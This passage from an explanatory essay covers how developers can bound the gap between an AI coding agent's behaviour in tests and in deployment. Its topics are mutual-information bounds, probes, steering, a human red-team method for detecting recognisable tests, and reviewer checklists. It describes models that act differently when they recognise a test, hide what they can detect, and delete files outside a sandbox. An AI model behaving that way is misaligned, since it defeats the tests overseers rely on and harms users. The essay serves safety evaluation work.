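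Structural restrictions can apply to the model or to what the developer lets it do. Santos-Grueiro notes that tests might identify the behaviour of a very simple model, such as one with no memory. That doesn't help with language models, which are useful largely because they respond to context. Restricting permissions is more practical. If an agent cannot delete files in a situation no test has covered, *u* for deletion is zero there, whatever the agent's goals. The developer then has to establish that the permission system works, which is a more familiar engineering problem.

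Another possible assumption is that the model receives very little information about whether it is in a test. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on the difference *V* between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

Here *V* is a total variation distance, and *I* is the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test. If tests and deployment are equally likely, *I* ranges from zero, when the observations contain no clue, to about 0.69, when they always reveal whether the model is in a test. An *I* of 0.01 still allows a gap of 14 percentage points. *I* would have to be no more than 0.00000002 to guarantee a gap of at most 20 per 100,000.

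This limit is never tighter than the one based on the total variation distance between test and deployment contexts, and it is no easier to apply. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* also describes the problem in terms of leaked information, but does not claim that anyone can directly measure or remove that information in practice.

Evidence from inside the model could distinguish two models that behave identically in tests, provided that they compute their answers differently. Srivastava calculates how many samples would be enough if the tester has a probe that detects the dangerous internal state. If γ is the probe's quality, where 1 is perfect and values near 0 are little better than guessing, the number of samples is

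*m* = [18/(γ²*e*²)] × ln(12/η)

where *e* is the acceptable error and η is the risk of exceeding it. With a γ of 0.8 and a 5% risk, about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the deployment rate to within one percentage point. An error of 20 per 100,000 would take about 3.9 billion. Srivastava also lets this tester use samples from deployment, which a developer doesn't have before release.

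Steering is another way to use a model's internal state. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026) took the steering direction from the original model, before it was trained to behave differently in tests, and the direction still worked on the trained model. A developer might therefore be able to take a direction from an early version of a model and use it on a later version that has learned to react to tests. Relying on this would still require assuming that the later version represents tests and deployment in much the same way as the earlier one.

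### Where uncovered situations come from

New tools and permissions are the most predictable source of untested situations. If the coding agent gains a connector to a company's file storage and uses it in 2% of turns after release, 200,000 of its 10 million daily turns are outside the old sample. The same tool can also create new situations when users give it wider permissions, as happened with the deletions outside a sandbox.

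Use changes for other reasons too. People try harder tasks when they hear that a model is better, and new customers bring work that earlier customers didn't have. An average can hide how unevenly untested situations are spread across people. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow. Snow may be rare across all journeys, but a driver in a snowy region meets it on nearly every trip. Likewise, a β of 1 in 10,000 could mean that many customers each have one turn outside the tests, or that every turn from a single customer is outside them.

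Even if the developer anticipates every tool and every customer, tests will still differ from deployment in how much harm the model can do. A test has to be safe, so the developer limits that harm. A useful deployment gives the model some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. Researchers call the move from one to the other the *safe-to-dangerous shift*. This is why OpenAI's tool simulator had to return made-up results when the model tried to send a message or delete a record. Better simulation can make the difference harder to notice, but eliminating the difference would make the test as dangerous as deployment.

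The same difference makes it hard to measure evaluation awareness before release. A direct measurement would compare how the new model acts in tests and in deployment, but the developer wants the result before deployment, to decide whether deployment is safe. A mock deployment doesn't solve the problem, because a safe mock deployment is also a test. A model that can't distinguish it from other tests might still recognise a real deployment.

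The developer can count the model's remarks about tests or read its internal state with a probe, but still needs data from deployment to check whether these measures work there. Previous models can supply some of this data, but the new model may differ from them in the ability the developer is trying to measure.

A developer could argue indirectly that the model shouldn't be able to recognise a real deployment, because it can't tell a mock deployment from a test and a real one would be even harder to tell from a test. The weak point is the claim that a real one would be harder. To establish it, the developer has to know which clues a real deployment contains, including ones that nobody has thought of.

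### Using people in place of the model

A 2026 proposal would have trusted people, rather than the untrusted model, explore the dangerous environment. A human *red team*, a group that deliberately looks for weaknesses, works in two settings without knowing which is which. One closely follows the real evaluation. The other stands in for deployment and carries real risk, because the team can use coding tools, run jobs on a computing cluster and reach the internet. The team examines each setting, for instance by checking whether tool results look realistic, then judges whether it is a test.

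People may miss statistical patterns in text that a language model would catch. The developer therefore also fine-tunes a language model as a classifier, using transcripts of the team's sessions with the correct labels. Asking an untrusted model for its opinion would be less reliable, since it might hide what it can recognise. The proponents think a model of roughly expert ability is unlikely to resist fine-tuning on correct labels. The classifier only reads transcripts, so it can't do damage in the environment.

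They compare this with cheaper and riskier ways to get the transcripts:

| Source of the transcripts | Strength of the evidence | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the classifier sees only the prompt | Weak | Completely safe | Cheap |
| A model already in use | Stronger | Slightly risky | Fairly cheap |
| A trusted human red team | Intended as an upper bound | Safe | Expensive |
| The new, untrusted model | Direct measurement | Greatest risk | Fairly cheap |

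The prompt-only check is useful for discarding obviously unrealistic tests before doing anything else. An older model already in use can explore, but it normally has little reason to search hard for signs of a test. The developer could instruct it to search, but the result would still reflect the older model's ability.

If the model can't tell tests from real use more accurately than the red team can, the gap in its behavior between the two settings is at most 2*A* − 1, where *A* is the red team's accuracy. The same formula applies to the best possible judge's accuracy.

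Suppose the team correctly identifies 210 of 400 independent sessions, or 52.5%. At 95% confidence, its true accuracy could be as high as about 56.6%, so the gap could be as large as 13 percentage points. This result would rule out a model that behaves well in every test and badly in every deployment, but it would be of little use to a developer who wants to promise at most 20 extra deletions per 100,000 turns.

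The argument also requires the team and its classifier to be at least as good as the model at finding and interpreting clues. The proponents therefore limit it to models that are no better than human experts at certain tasks whose results are hard to check. They expect models far beyond that level to recognise tests, and people could no longer stand in for those models. They still consider the limited case worthwhile because models of about expert ability may be capable enough to help develop safety measures for more powerful ones.

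The proponents identify exploration as the main gap in their argument. The classifier reads a session only after the people have finished choosing what to examine. A model might notice a subtle pattern early in a task and use it to decide where to look next, gathering evidence the people never collected. The proponents say they have no strong evidence about whether current models can do this.

People can use some clues that the model can't. They notice how long they wait for a reply, and they may know about events after the model's training ended. These clues could make the team more accurate than the model, in which case the upper limit would be too high but still valid. The developer could ask the team to explain its reasoning to a judge, who would discount such clues. But people may find it hard to ignore a clue they have already seen, and a classifier can't be told to ignore one.

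The classifier should also be scored on whole kinds of evaluation that were left out of its training, to show whether it can recognise unfamiliar tests. If it is scored only on the kinds it was trained on, it may do well by recognising just the ones the developer happened to build.

A few recognisable real situations can matter more than how realistic the tests are on average. One critic of the proposal therefore objects that a developer can't use a small number of tests to limit how recognisable the most recognisable of a billion deployments will be. Suppose the red team completes 10,000 sessions without finding clear proof that it is in deployment. By the 3/*n* rule, such proof could still appear in 3 of every 10,000 real sessions, or 300,000 in a billion.

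The result still limits how often these situations arise. A share of 3 in 10,000 may be acceptable if each failure deletes one file that the user can recover, but not if a single failure would be a catastrophe. The developer could try to extrapolate from the most recognisable sessions, as Jones and colleagues did from the riskiest queries, but would have to assume the trend continues far beyond the sample. The proponents claim a limit only if the situations the model encounters don't change during deployment.

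As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published results from the full experiment. The published realism scores come mostly from language models that read finished transcripts, which is closer to the less resource-intensive levels in the table. Even a successful experiment would cover only recognition, not the other causes of the gap.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer should first ask what the developer's bound applies to. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate for a system of agents as a bound together with its assumptions and its scope, which includes the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the agents are connected. The certificate doesn't apply outside that scope, so it doesn't cover a new mix of tasks or an upgraded model.

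The developer should list everything excluded from the sample, with its share of real use. In the earlier example, filters removed 30% of turns. If the developer claims a limit for the whole product but hasn't tested those turns separately, β is at least 0.3, and the limit on deletions is at least 3 million a day. A developer reporting a much lower limit has to say that it applies only to the other 70%.

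The reviewer also needs a list of what will be different at launch from the sampled conversations, including new tools, wider permissions, longer periods of unsupervised work and changes to the standing instructions. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which proposes safety cases for systems of several agents, calls for a new certification after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rules. The developer can use the same procedure for the new deployment but needs to collect new numbers.

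If the limit depends on tests being hard to recognise, the reviewer should judge the discriminator's strength by asking who or what made the comparison, whether it could explore or only read transcripts, and how many independent sessions it saw. The developer should also report the discriminator's accuracy on kinds of test absent from its training, and say whether the same discriminator was used to make the tests more realistic.

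The developer should give a reason for any value of β. One source of evidence is the previous release. The developer can take the test sample as it stood before that release and count how many later turns involved a tool, permission or kind of task that the sample couldn't have contained. If 12 of 100,000 independent turns did, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for β would already be too low. The count would still leave out differences that the model can detect but the developer has no label for.

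A limit on access gives a firmer reason. If the developer allows a new tool in at most 1 of every 100,000 turns during its first week, the tool can add at most 1 in 100,000 to β that week. The developer can then test the tool on the conversations it produces before raising the cap.

The developer should also say how it will check β after release. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, explain that engineers can't settle assumptions about a program's environment until they know what that environment is. They propose monitoring the environment while the program runs. For the coding agent, a monitor could count turns with untested tools or permissions and alert the developer when their share exceeds the claimed β. If the developer can't justify its β, the reviewer should treat the uncovered share as unknown, and the inequality then gives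 no limit.
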